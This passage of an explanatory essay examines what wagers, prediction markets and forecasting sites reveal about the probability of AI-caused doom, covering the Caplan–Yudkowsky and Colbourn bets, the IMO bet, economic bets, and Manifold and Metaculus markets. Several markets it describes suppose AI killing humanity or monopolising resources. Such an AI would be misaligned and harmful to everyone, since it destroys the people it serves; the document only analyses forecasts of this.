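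By then Colbourn already had a much larger bet running. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Vasco Grilo, a donor who had lost faith in work on existential risk, describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he picks. Grilo wanted more money for animal welfare charities, and he put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million.

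| | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive | Deadline | Real return per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 20.8% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 20.6% |

### What the terms imply

Money that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. The 2017 bet lasts just under 13 years, so its annual return is 5.5%. Caplan announced the 2026 bet on his blog *Bet On It* on 21 April, 3.7 years before it ends, so its annual return is 20.6%. These are real returns because the repayments rise with inflation.

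Now take a pessimist who spends the money at once and cares as much about spending in 2030 as about spending today. With p as her probability of doom before the deadline, she gains $100 for certain and has a 1 − p chance of paying $200. She breaks even when

100 − 200 × (1 − p) = 0, so p = 50%.

If she discounts later spending by 2% a year, the break-even point falls to about 35% for the 2017 bet and 46% for the 2026 one.

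A 50% chance of doom over 13 years equals a constant risk of about 5% a year, while the same chance over 3.7 years equals about 17% a year. Caplan thinks pessimists should still prefer the newer bet, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. His conclusion follows only for people who now put the risk over the next few years at around 50%.

These bets are rare, largely because the two sides can seldom agree on a repayment. Grilo notes that shares have returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate $100 grows to $163 in ten years, so an optimist who pays a pessimist $100 now should want at least $163 back if the world survives. A pessimist who shares Hubinger's 10% probability of the world ending within ten years should promise no more than $111, since 111 × 0.9 is about 100. They can agree only if the pessimist's probability is above about 39%,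 and most people who worry about AI are well below that.

A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post describes a different bet, which he says he made with Yudkowsky in 2008. He paid $10 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to profit if he gives that combination less than a 1% chance. This bet is closer to the real dispute, which is about what happens once such a system exists, although Yudkowsky also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds one.

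### A loan would do the same job

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will repay their mortgage either if the world ends.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a probability from the terms. Suppose Colbourn could have borrowed $250 from a bank at 10% a year above inflation. By January 2030 he would owe about $356, instead of the $500 he owes Caplan. If humanity dies out, he repays neither. The loan is therefore better than the bet whether his probability of doom is 1% or 99%, and accepting the bet makes financial sense only if he can't borrow at less than about 20%. Several commenters made the same point to Colbourn about his bet with Grilo. One estimated that he could have borrowed the €10,000 and paid back about €15,000.

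Grilo answers that a pessimist should borrow from banks until their terms are as bad as the bet's, and then take the bet as well. This is sound, but it means we can infer something about her beliefs from the bet only if we also know how much credit she had left.

Taking the optimist's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of what someone believes about doom. Imagine a saver who gives doom by 2030 a 40% chance and has $250 to put away. The money would grow to about $299 in shares earning 5%, or $500 if he lent it to Colbourn. Both sums are worthless if everyone dies, so his 40% doesn't affect the comparison. If he trusts Colbourn to pay, he should lend to him as readily as Caplan did. Some of the people who offered to bet against Colbourn in 2024 described themselves as worried about AI.

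Caplan wrote in 2017 that he saw the bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and that he would happily have bet against the end of the world from any cause. He still thought rates of 5.5% or more were far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

Yudkowsky's own explanation makes the 2017 bet even weaker evidence. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol and the other on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. So he joked that he would exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the survival of the world. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view, so it doesn't show that he gave doom by 2030 a 50% chance.

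### Will the pessimist pay?

The risk that the pessimist won't repay matters more to the optimist than the risk of doom. If shares would return 5% a year, the 2017 bet is a better investment for Caplan only if the chance that Yudkowsky repays him is above about 94%. Colbourn's bets offer higher returns, so they can be worth taking with a lower chance of repayment. Grilo calculated that he needed to recover 60% of what Colbourn would owe him, and he expected to recover 90%.

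Asking the pessimist for security, as an ordinary lender would, defeats the purpose of the bet. If she receives $250 and locks away $500 to guarantee repayment, she has $250 less to spend before the deadline than she would without the bet. A commenter on Grilo's post credits this objection to Yudkowsky. The pessimist gains only if she can spend the money, but the more freely she can spend it, the less the optimist can count on being repaid.

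Colbourn had to find a way to guarantee repayment when he offered to bet up to $250,000. He considered putting up a house in Manchester as collateral, but he had heard that a court might not enforce the contract. An escrow account would have tied up his money, and an automated contract backed by cryptocurrency would have required collateral worth far more than the debt. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake. In 2025 another donor got round part of the problem with a conditional gift deed. The donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised $7,500 in two instalments, provided more than a billion people were alive on each payment date.

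A pessimist's reliability may also depend on her beliefs. One of Caplan's readers thought Yudkowsky's credit risk was tied to his devotion to the idea of AI doom. Someone who becomes convinced in 2029 that the end is months away has little reason to save for a debt due in 2030. Colbourn rejects that reasoning for himself because, he says, destroying shared goods for short-term gain is what got humanity into this danger.

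### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan also says he has never met anyone who expects AI doom and claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He says people who expect doom obviously would do this if they took their own view seriously.

The argument is stronger against some pessimists than others. Take someone who can spend $50,000 this year and $50,000 in the year, four years from now, when a loan would fall due. She can borrow at 10% above inflation, so each $1,000 borrowed costs her $1,464 if she is alive. Assume also that doubling her spending is worth the same to her whatever level she starts from. She should then choose the loan B, in thousands of dollars, that maximises

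ln(50 + B) + (1 − p) × ln(50 − 1.464B).

| Chance of doom within four years | Best amount to borrow |
|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing |
| 50% | About $6,100 |
| 90% | About $26,500 |

Even at a 50% chance of doom, she should borrow only about an eighth of a year's spending, because she is as likely as not to survive, and a large debt would then hurt her more than the extra spending had pleased her. Below about 32%, she shouldn't borrow at all. Caplan's "massive" borrowing makes sense only for people who are nearly certain of doom and expect it soon.

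Most of the alarming estimates don't meet both conditions. Yudkowsky's and Irving's have no date, and a four-year loan taken out in 2026 would come due long before a superintelligence built in 2045. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over its ten years, comes to only about 4% over the four years of the loan.

Many people can't borrow much. Colbourn, who expected to be worth at least half a million dollars in 2027, said banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate could rise and a market crash could force him to sell.

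Caplan imagines pessimists spending the money to enjoy their last years, but someone who thinks catastrophe is avoidable may care more about avoiding it. Colbourn gave the money from Grilo's bet to PauseAI because he believed a euro there in 2024 would do more good than two at the end of 2027. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, which a bank loan wouldn't have done. Others may find little comfort in spending more. People who feared nuclear war in the 1960s seldom ran up huge debts, and it would be odd to call them insincere for that.

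Still, Caplan has a point about anyone who claims to be 90% sure of extinction within four years, has good credit, and saves for a pension as usual. Colbourn came closer than most to acting on his beliefs. He expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived, so he put his chance of having to repay Grilo at roughly 50%. By his own estimates the bet was about even, not counting the publicity or his hope that his investments would more than double.

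### A gold medal by 2025

Christiano and Yudkowsky instead looked for an earlier event that their views of AI led them to forecast differently. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

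They staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. Treating the figures as 8% and 16%, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky

log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit,

which means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice the weight of Christiano's. With no gold medal, Christiano would earn log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit, and should get about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight. Christiano later softened this, since neither of them had thought hard about the olympiad and it would be reasonable not to update much.

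When AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, pushed the probability of a gold to 93%. But people disagreed about whether the result met the conditions of the bet. Early in the discussion, Yudkowsky had talked about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's final version required an AI built before the contest. An AI finished in the autumn would therefore meet only Yudkowsky's wording. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano hoped that both the market and the bet would follow his version because it was more precise.

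The medal was also a noisy measure of what interested them. Solving four or five problems can be enough for gold, and some problems that are difficult for people are routine for a computer, so an AI might win gold in a lucky year without being able to do the hardest mathematics. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%.

The result is fair evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, though even Yudkowsky had given it only a 16% chance. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI would turn on people.

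Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". In the comments, Christiano offered a bet on whether the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky would win only when the end looked too close for four such years to happen first, and that Yudkowsky would have little use for the winnings by then.

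### Bets on the economy

In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would stay roughly normal for three years. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that people make extraordinary claims about AI without being held to the burden of proof. He chose to settle the bet with economic statistics because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep redefining terms such as AGI. Kling quotes his defense of this choice in *AI and the Economy*.

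To win, deBoer would need a long list of conditions all to hold on 14 February 2029. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, reproduces several of them:

- US unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force.
- No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.
- GDP, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level.
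- Productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years.

Alexander doesn't seem to have accepted deBoer's bet. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, reports that he balked, and he apparently made a counter-offer. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* is a market on who would win if the two had agreed to the original terms. In February 2026, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance.

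That seems low for such generous limits, but he would have lost the bet if any one condition had failed. Twelve independent conditions that each have a 96% chance of holding would all hold only about 61% of the time. The condition about occupations was probably the weakest. zeshen agreed with deBoer on every condition quoted except that one, because some of the categories are small enough to lose half their jobs without any general upheaval.

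The offer could have tested claims that AI would cause mass unemployment or runaway growth before 2029. It would have done little to settle the argument about doom, because someone could expect a normal economy in February 2029 and a catastrophe in 2035. DeBoer could also have lost because of a war, a pandemic or an AI boom that made nearly everyone better off.

Caplan and Karnofsky deliberately combined good and bad outcomes in one bet. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the probability of either outcome is 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of 7.2% a year. Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether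 the change will be good or bad, so the bet suits his view. The result can't show whether AI turned out well, because he would win the same $5,000 after a boom or a collapse. Caplan will judge the result and has promised to count output that official statistics would miss, such as the work of AI systems building things in space for their own purposes.

A larger bet from August 2026 depends less on judgement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms between the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies, who staked $60,000, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who staked $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if official US GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The terms also count only humans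 as people, in case the statisticians ever include AI systems in the population.

The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, so MacAskill's side should think it more likely than that and Moll's side less likely. But 20% isn't exactly either side's probability. After such a boom, the winners would probably already be richer, so the money would matter less to them. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk. If catastrophe came before the boom appeared in the statistics, his side would collect nothing.

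Pessimists could avoid that last problem by betting on laws that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. Suppose someone gives a moratorium a 20% chance and believes it would greatly improve her own chance of living to old age. A ticket that pays $100 if the moratorium passes has an expected payout of $20, but she might pay $25 for it, because she would be paid in the future where she is more likely to live to spend the money. If many people traded that way on an exchange, the price would overstate the chance of a moratorium. They would also tie up money they could have spent campaigning for a moratorium, and give whoever took the other side of the bet a reason to campaign against it.

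## What do prediction markets and forecasting platforms show?

A private bet needs two people who disagree, can settle on terms and trust each other to pay. A prediction market removes most of these difficulties because people trade standard contracts with strangers and the exchange holds the money. Anyone can also see the market price.

### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 15 cents as a 15% chance. In 2025, rumours about President Trump's health pushed the price of one contract on Kalshi, an American exchange, to 15 cents. It paid out if Vice President Vance became president by the end of the year. A winning $15 stake would have returned $100, as Fortune explains. Traders who thought the chance was only 5% could buy the opposite contract, which paid $1 if Vance didn't become president by then,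 for about 85 cents. They would expect to make about 10 cents on each one, and their buying would bring down the price of the first contract.

This correction works less well when the profit is small or slow to arrive. The Ringer (2026) found that in January the exchange Polymarket gave an 8% chance that the US would confirm the existence of alien life before 2027, while Kalshi gave 12.9%. A trader could have bought "yes" on Polymarket for 8 cents and "no" on Kalshi for about 87.1 cents. If both exchanges applied the same definition, the pair would have cost 95.1 cents and paid $1 whatever happened. But few traders would tie up their money for most of a year to earn about 5% before fees.

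### What would an extinction contract be worth?

If an exchange offered contracts on human extinction by the end of 2100, a "yes" contract would pay out only when its holder was dead and could not use the money. Even someone certain of extinction should pay nothing for it, unless she hopes to resell it first.

A "no" contract has a different problem, which is the wait of about 74 years. At 4% interest, the value today of $1 at the end of 2100 is

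1 ÷ 1.04⁷⁴ ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 cents, even to someone certain of survival. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance should pay the same 5.5 cents because, as with prepaid bets, the savings she would otherwise hold are worthless in the same futures. The price of "no" would therefore depend on interest rates and hardly at all on the chance of extinction.

An exchange also has to collect a full dollar for each pair of "yes" and "no" contracts. If one trader pays 5.5 cents for "no", another has to pay 94.5 cents for "yes", and nobody has a reason to do that. The table shows how the problem grows as the deadline gets later, for a trader who sees no risk and can earn 4% elsewhere.

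| Time until the contract settles | Most she should pay for "no" | Matching price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.2 cents | 3.8 cents |
| 10 years | 67.6 cents | 32.4 cents |
| 24 years (2050) | 39.0 cents | 61.0 cents |
| 74 years (2100) | 5.5 cents | 94.5 cents |

If "yes" on a ten-year contract cost 30 cents, someone certain the event won't happen would still earn more from a savings account than from betting against it. The same problem affects bets on any distant event, including harmless ones. An exchange could solve it by paying interest on the money it holds, and a sceptic would then pay close to a dollar for "no". But the price of "yes" on extinction would fall towards zero however frightened the traders were, because nobody wants to hold it.

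Resale could keep the "yes" price above zero. A trader might buy at 3 cents in a quiet month and hope to sell at 6 during a scare like the one in September 2026. The price would then reflect what traders expect others to pay.

### What the real-money exchanges list

Trading on real-money prediction markets regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) passed $25 billion in 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC proposes new rules for events contracts on prediction markets*. Some of that money was bet on AI, and PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* reports $8.1 million of trading on which company would have the best model.

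Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket seems to list a contract on human extinction. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said "We don't list markets directly tied to death", according to 404 Media's *Kalshi and Polymarket bet that the depravity economy has no bottom*. He was defending a market on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. Customers had spent $54 million on it, and it became hard to settle after Khamenei was assassinated. Polymarket has been more permissive, but it also seems to have a limit. It removed a market on a nuclear detonation in 2026 after a few hours and nearly $1 million of trading, according to *Everything is gambling now*.

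American law doesn't clearly forbid an extinction contract. Proskauer's *CFTC proposes new framework for event contracts* explains that an exchange can list a new contract by certifying for itself that the contract follows the rules, and the CFTC can then prohibit it. The CFTC may do this if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming and is against the public interest. The law firm Cahill notes that a 2011 CFTC rule banned all five categories without defining them, which has led to disputes almost every time anyone tried to apply it. In June 2026 the CFTC (2026) proposed to clarify what the categories cover and to adopt a list of factors for judging the public interest.

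Extinction isn't one of the five categories. A contract on AI wiping out humanity in a war might fall under them, but a contract on AI doing so by accident might not. A common objection to contracts on death is that a trader could cause the death and collect, but nobody could collect after extinction. The larger obstacle is that an exchange would struggle to find anyone with a reason to buy "yes".

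### Play money and points

Extinction questions appear on sites where users don't bet real money. On Manifold, people trade with a play currency called mana, written Ṁ, and new users get Ṁ1,000 free. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into a community prediction and scores each user once the answer is known.

Neither Manifold nor Metaculus has found a way to reward people for correctly predicting extinction. A Manifold trader who is right about extinction won't be alive to use her mana, the site's play money. A Metaculus user who enters 0.1% will score well if humanity survives, and won't be scored if it doesn't. Some forecasters have joked about entering low numbers for that reason. Their remaining motives are to answer honestly and to look sensible to other users in the meantime.

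*AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold markets created by its author, Kendiukhov. One is on how AI would kill everyone, if it did. The leading answer was gradual monopolisation of resources by AI, ahead of an engineered pandemic. Another is on which organisation would be responsible. Kendiukhov wrote careful rules for it, covering joint responsibility, modified copies of a model and misuse by people, but the market could pay out only if nobody was left to apply them. Another user has made a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would settle the relevant markets correctly.

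A commenter on Kendiukhov's list describes markets like these as "mana-weighted polls". The description fits, and polls can be useful. But people join a Manifold market because they enjoy the question, whereas a researcher running a poll tries to control who takes part. Traders with the most mana or the strongest feelings also have the most influence, instead of each respondent counting once.

### Yudkowsky's market on an "okay" outcome

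The best-known market of this kind asks about success. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, Yudkowsky offers fifteen explanations, lettered A to O, for how AGI might turn out acceptably, along with a catch-all and a joke. By 23 February 2026 the market had 593 traders and about Ṁ370,000 of trading. It closes in 2200. These were the leading options on that date, in paraphrase:

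| Why things went well | Price |
|---|---|
| J. A simple method just works, such as training AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind | 19% |
| I. Progress is slow enough for people to learn from each problem before the next | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no other option describes | 16% |
| C. Aligning AI is easier than Yudkowsky expects, and the leading developers manage it in time | 9% |
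| M. AI does the alignment research for us | 9% |
| B. Humanity delays AI and makes a huge effort to solve alignment first | 6% |
| K. A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes today's | 6% |
| O. Early AI makes civilisation saner and better at cooperating | 5% |
| A. The world agrees not to build AGI until people have found another way forward, such as enhancing human intelligence | 3% |

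The option prices assume an okay outcome and add up to 100%, so they don't show how likely an okay outcome is. Suppose two traders both think 19% is the right price for option J. If one gives an okay outcome a 2% chance and the other gives it a 95% chance, the first puts the overall chance of success by that route at about 0.4% and the second at about 18%. They could trade in this market for years without discovering how much they disagree about the chance of an okay outcome.

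In July 2025, a related market on Manifold implied a 29% chance that Yudkowsky's market would end with no valid answer. That figure doesn't measure the probability of a bad outcome either, because Yudkowsky's market could be cancelled for administrative reasons, and a trader who expects everyone to die has nothing to gain from buying the contract.

Yudkowsky warned that the format can make success sound more likely than it is, because it splits good outcomes into fifteen stories but groups all the bad ones together. This is his "multiple stage fallacy" in reverse, since it lists many alternatives rather than many requirements. One trader replied that things could go well in even more ways than he had listed.

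The relative prices are some evidence of what these traders think success would look like. A commenter on *Arguably the most important topic*, a LessWrong discussion of the market, grouped the stories by how they work, using an earlier set of prices. Excluding the catch-all, about 74% of the probability was on stories that she thought relied mostly on luck, with things turning out well without anyone in particular being very competent.

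Another commenter noticed that the option closest to ordinary scepticism, that nothing much smarter than humanity can be built, had one of the lowest prices. He suspected that people with strong opinions about AI risk dominate the trading. That seems likely, because someone who expects AI to be a mild disappointment would have little reason to bet on fifteen ways to survive it.

The options also overlap. For example, slow progress could give people time for a huge alignment effort. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* handles this better because traders bet separately on features of a good future, and several can be true at once. They gave a 52% chance that people had slowed AI down and 41% that alignment had been relatively easy, but only 25 people had traded.

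### Is a fifth of everything enough?

Yudkowsky's definition of "okay" requires that existing people not die or suffer any other awful fate, and that the future achieve at least 20% of the value it could have had if AI had gone as well as possible. He measures the best case by what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Nearly all the matter and energy a future civilisation could use lies beyond Earth, so the second condition depends mainly on how other galaxies are used.

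Most people would set a lower bar for a good outcome. A commenter on *Arguably the most important topic* asks why a 20% share of the universe should be okay for humanity when 0.00002% is not. If an AI took almost everything and left humanity the smaller share, that would still be unimaginable wealth, and he thinks it would feel great. Another compares the situation to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, where surviving is an okay result even if the ticket loses. A third finds it disingenuous to warn that AI will very probably be bad for humans while counting hundreds of galaxies full of thriving humans as a bad outcome.

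Defenders of the threshold argue that a person might be angry to learn that their life could have been a million times better and that somebody else had decided the difference wasn't worth worrying about. If value rises in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, getting only a tiny share of the universe would be a terrible loss, even though nobody alive would notice it. A more modest reply, apparently from Yudkowsky himself, calls the 20% line "arbitrary and personal", the level at which he would take the deal and stop looking for a better one.

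The argument depends on what someone wants from the future, so no forecast can settle it, but it does affect how to read the market. If everyone now alive were safe, free and happy but AI controlled 90% of the galaxies, most readers would not call that a catastrophe, yet it would not count as "okay" under these rules. A trader on Manifold argued that capturing so much value is much harder than alignment. Subtracting the chance of an okay outcome from 100% to get p(doom) would therefore include many futures that most people would be delighted with.

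### From 1% to 33% and back

The price of Option E has moved oddly. In this outcome, nobody manages to align the AI, but its own strange motives happen to lead it to fill the universe with cheerful life and treat existing people well.

| Date | Price of option E | Traders in the market | Total trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025 | 1% | 553 | Ṁ350,000 |
| 14 September 2025 | 1.9% | 578 | Ṁ360,000 |
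| 24 November 2025 | 1.5% | 582 | Ṁ370,000 |
| 15 December 2025 | 33% | 585 | Ṁ370,000 |
| 23 February 2026 | 1.3% | 593 | Ṁ370,000 |

In mid-December, option E was the favourite by a wide margin. Someone looking at the market that day could have reported that forecasters thought a lucky accident was the most likely route to a good future.

None of the traders who commented explained the jump, so its cause is unknown, but it probably wasn't news about AI. Manifold showed only three more traders than in late November, and the rounded trading total hadn't changed, so traders must have exchanged less than about Ṁ10,000 across all the options. Ten new users could have supplied that much with their free mana, as could one established trader.

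Older comments show how easily one user could move the odds. One user on Manifold calculated that spending Ṁ3 on a particular answer would have taken it from 0% to 10% and into fourth place. Another said he had bought option E up from 1% to 8% because he thought many kinds of superintelligence might end up valuing happiness. Option K once reached 80%, and the explanation on Manifold was that a user called Krantz "has strong beliefs about it". Krantz wrote that he bet mainly to get ideas in front of people who influence research. In the sister market, where users write their own options, the top two answers in July 2025 were a "truth economy", which Krantz promotes, at 15% and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%.

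Betting to correct such a price and then waiting for the market to resolve would be a poor investment. With E at 33%, a trader could pay Ṁ67 to receive Ṁ100 in 2200 if any other option won, a return of about 0.23% a year. But a trader who bet against E in December and sold in February could have made over 40%, because E's price had fallen back by then. Her profit would depend on what other traders did, not on what AI does before 2200. One commenter called the market a "Keynesian beauty contest", after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

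### Why Metaculus gives 51% and 3%

Metaculus forecasts are harder for one user to move, because users can't buy extra influence. Its forecasts about how AI turns out still differ widely from one question to another.

The most direct forecast is Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition* (2020), on whether the world will make a positive transition to AI that is radically smarter than people. In April 2025 the community prediction was 50.8%, from 415 forecasters, with a displayed range of 22% to 70%. That may seem pessimistic beside the 3% chance of extinction or near-extinction through AI by 2100 that *The Economics of p(doom)* reports from the same site.

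Both can be right, because one is about success by 2300 and the other about a single kind of failure by 2100. With invented numbers, and assuming that a world which never builds such AI counts as a "no", the possibilities might be:

- 51% that the transition goes well
- 3% that AI wipes out nearly everyone by 2100
- 10% that it does so in the following two centuries
- 12% that people survive but permanently lose control
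- 24% that nobody builds such AI, or that the result is too mixed to call positive

The 51% forecast may not be informative, even though it is consistent. The question closes in 2300, so none of the 415 forecasters will learn their score, and an answer near 50% on a vague question about the distant future may mean little more than that they don't know.

The 3% for AI seems to have more structure behind it. Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. In June 2026, two other questions on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more. Multiplying them gives

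0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6%, close to that 3%. A 95% fall would still leave about 400 million people, so this is near-extinction at most.

Forecasters give literal extinction a lower probability. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause and has attracted about 1,700 forecasters. The community prediction was 1% in November 2025 and 2% by the end of August 2026. When it was 1%, forecasters on a separate question gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The AI forecast could be higher, despite covering only one cause, if a few thousand survivors would probably keep humanity from dying out. The difference may also be due to rounding or to the small number of people, 76, who had answered the AI question. The AI Impacts surveys produced a similar oddity when different researchers answered differently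 worded questions.

These estimates are low even though in June 2026 Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in February 2033, which leaves 67 years for something to go wrong before 2100. Most of them must expect people to live alongside very capable AI for a long time. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) addresses this directly, and in October 2025 its 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%.

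A community prediction can also hide a worried minority. In October 2024, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* was 1.0%, but the mean was 13.2%. For example, the mean would be about that high if one forecaster in seven said 90% and the rest said 1%.

Metaculus users don't seem to expect great happiness in futures where people survive. On a related question about how happy people will be five years after AGI, 49 forecasters gave a median score of 5.18. If the question uses Gallup's scale, that is slightly below today's 5.44 and less optimistic than the forecast from LEAP's panel.

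### Questions that somebody can settle

Many of these problems disappear if a market covers an event that people will live to see, but finding one that is informative enough about the catastrophe is difficult.

In the Manifold market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (DismalScientist, 2024), traders bet on whether the median respondent to the next AI Impacts survey will put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 5%. In May 2026 the price was 69%, but only 49 people had traded, with a total volume of Ṁ3,300.

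Even this question caused arguments about how to settle it. A trader called Terminator2, apparently a bot, kept betting "no", arguing that the 2023 survey was the next one and its median was exactly 5%. The market's creator decided to wait for the 2024 round. The trader also pointed out that AI Impacts asks about disaster in several ways. The market depends on the question with five outcomes, but a careless reader could easily settle it using the 10% from the general extinction question.

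The threshold also means that a small change could decide the result. The median was 5% in three rounds, and the market would pay out if it then rose to 6%. That would show that researchers had become slightly more worried, but not whether they had good reason to be.

Other markets depend on what people will say later. In January 2025, a market listed beside Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025* gave a 75% chance that experts in 2050 will agree that the AI worries of the 2020s were justified. There will be experts to ask only if humanity survives. They might call the worries justified because precautions worked, or foolish because nothing went wrong, which would be a mistake if humanity had just been lucky. Kendiukhov has markets on whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. These could pay out before any catastrophe, but they measure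 only Yudkowsky's stated confidence.

Company statements are also an unreliable way to settle a market. *Forecasting AGI* discusses a market on whether OpenAI will announce that it has created AGI. OpenAI could announce early to attract attention, or delay because of its contract with Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Even a perfectly accurate price would therefore give only the probability of the announcement, not of AGI itself. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* warns more generally that a price may reflect short-term sentiment or the wording of a contract, and shouldn't count as definitive evidence about whether a scientific risk is serious.

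Suppose the wording is perfect and the market is busy. It gives a 40% chance that AI causes a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths by 2035. A reader thinks such a disaster would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 12%, and that a decade without one would lower it to 4%. Her overall estimate is

0.40 × 12% + 0.60 × 4% = 7.2%.

Only the 40% came from the market. If another reader thinks a disaster would frighten governments into acting, and puts both chances at 3%, the market doesn't change his estimate.

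Smaller disasters are still among the better substitutes, because people can count them. This is part of the idea behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September. In AIRO, leading AI models forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, says these range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of humanity, and that we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. We would have less reason to trust the models about large disasters if they proved badly wrong about small ones, but only somewhat more reason if they did well, because the step from a thousand deaths to 800 million is what superforecasters and AI experts disagree about.

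AIRO's models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The human experts the Institute cites for comparison gave 0.3% and 2%. Human traders can't collect on a bet if they die, which can distort their bets but not the models' forecasts. But the models have probably learned from many of the same surveys, interviews and forum posts that human forecasters read, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

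## Do interest rates and share prices show what investors expect?

Yudkowsky's market on how AGI might turn out well uses play money. In early 2023, by contrast, private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, whose prices depend partly on what people expect from the next few decades. In a post that January, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices therefore already reflected expectations about advanced AI. They interpreted those prices as a forecast that neither an AI boom nor an AI catastrophe was likely soon.

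### Two reasons to stop saving

One argument is about the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years. The same is true if they expect to be ten times richer by then, because they need the money more today. In both cases they lend less and try to borrow more, which raises the rate.

Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is:

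real rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + σ × growth

- **Impatience** is the extra return people want for waiting a year when nothing else changes. Chow and colleagues put it at 1%.
- **The yearly risk of extinction** is there because a bond is worthless if nobody is alive to collect.
- **Growth** is the yearly rise in how much people consume, and **σ** (sigma) is how fast extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If σ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

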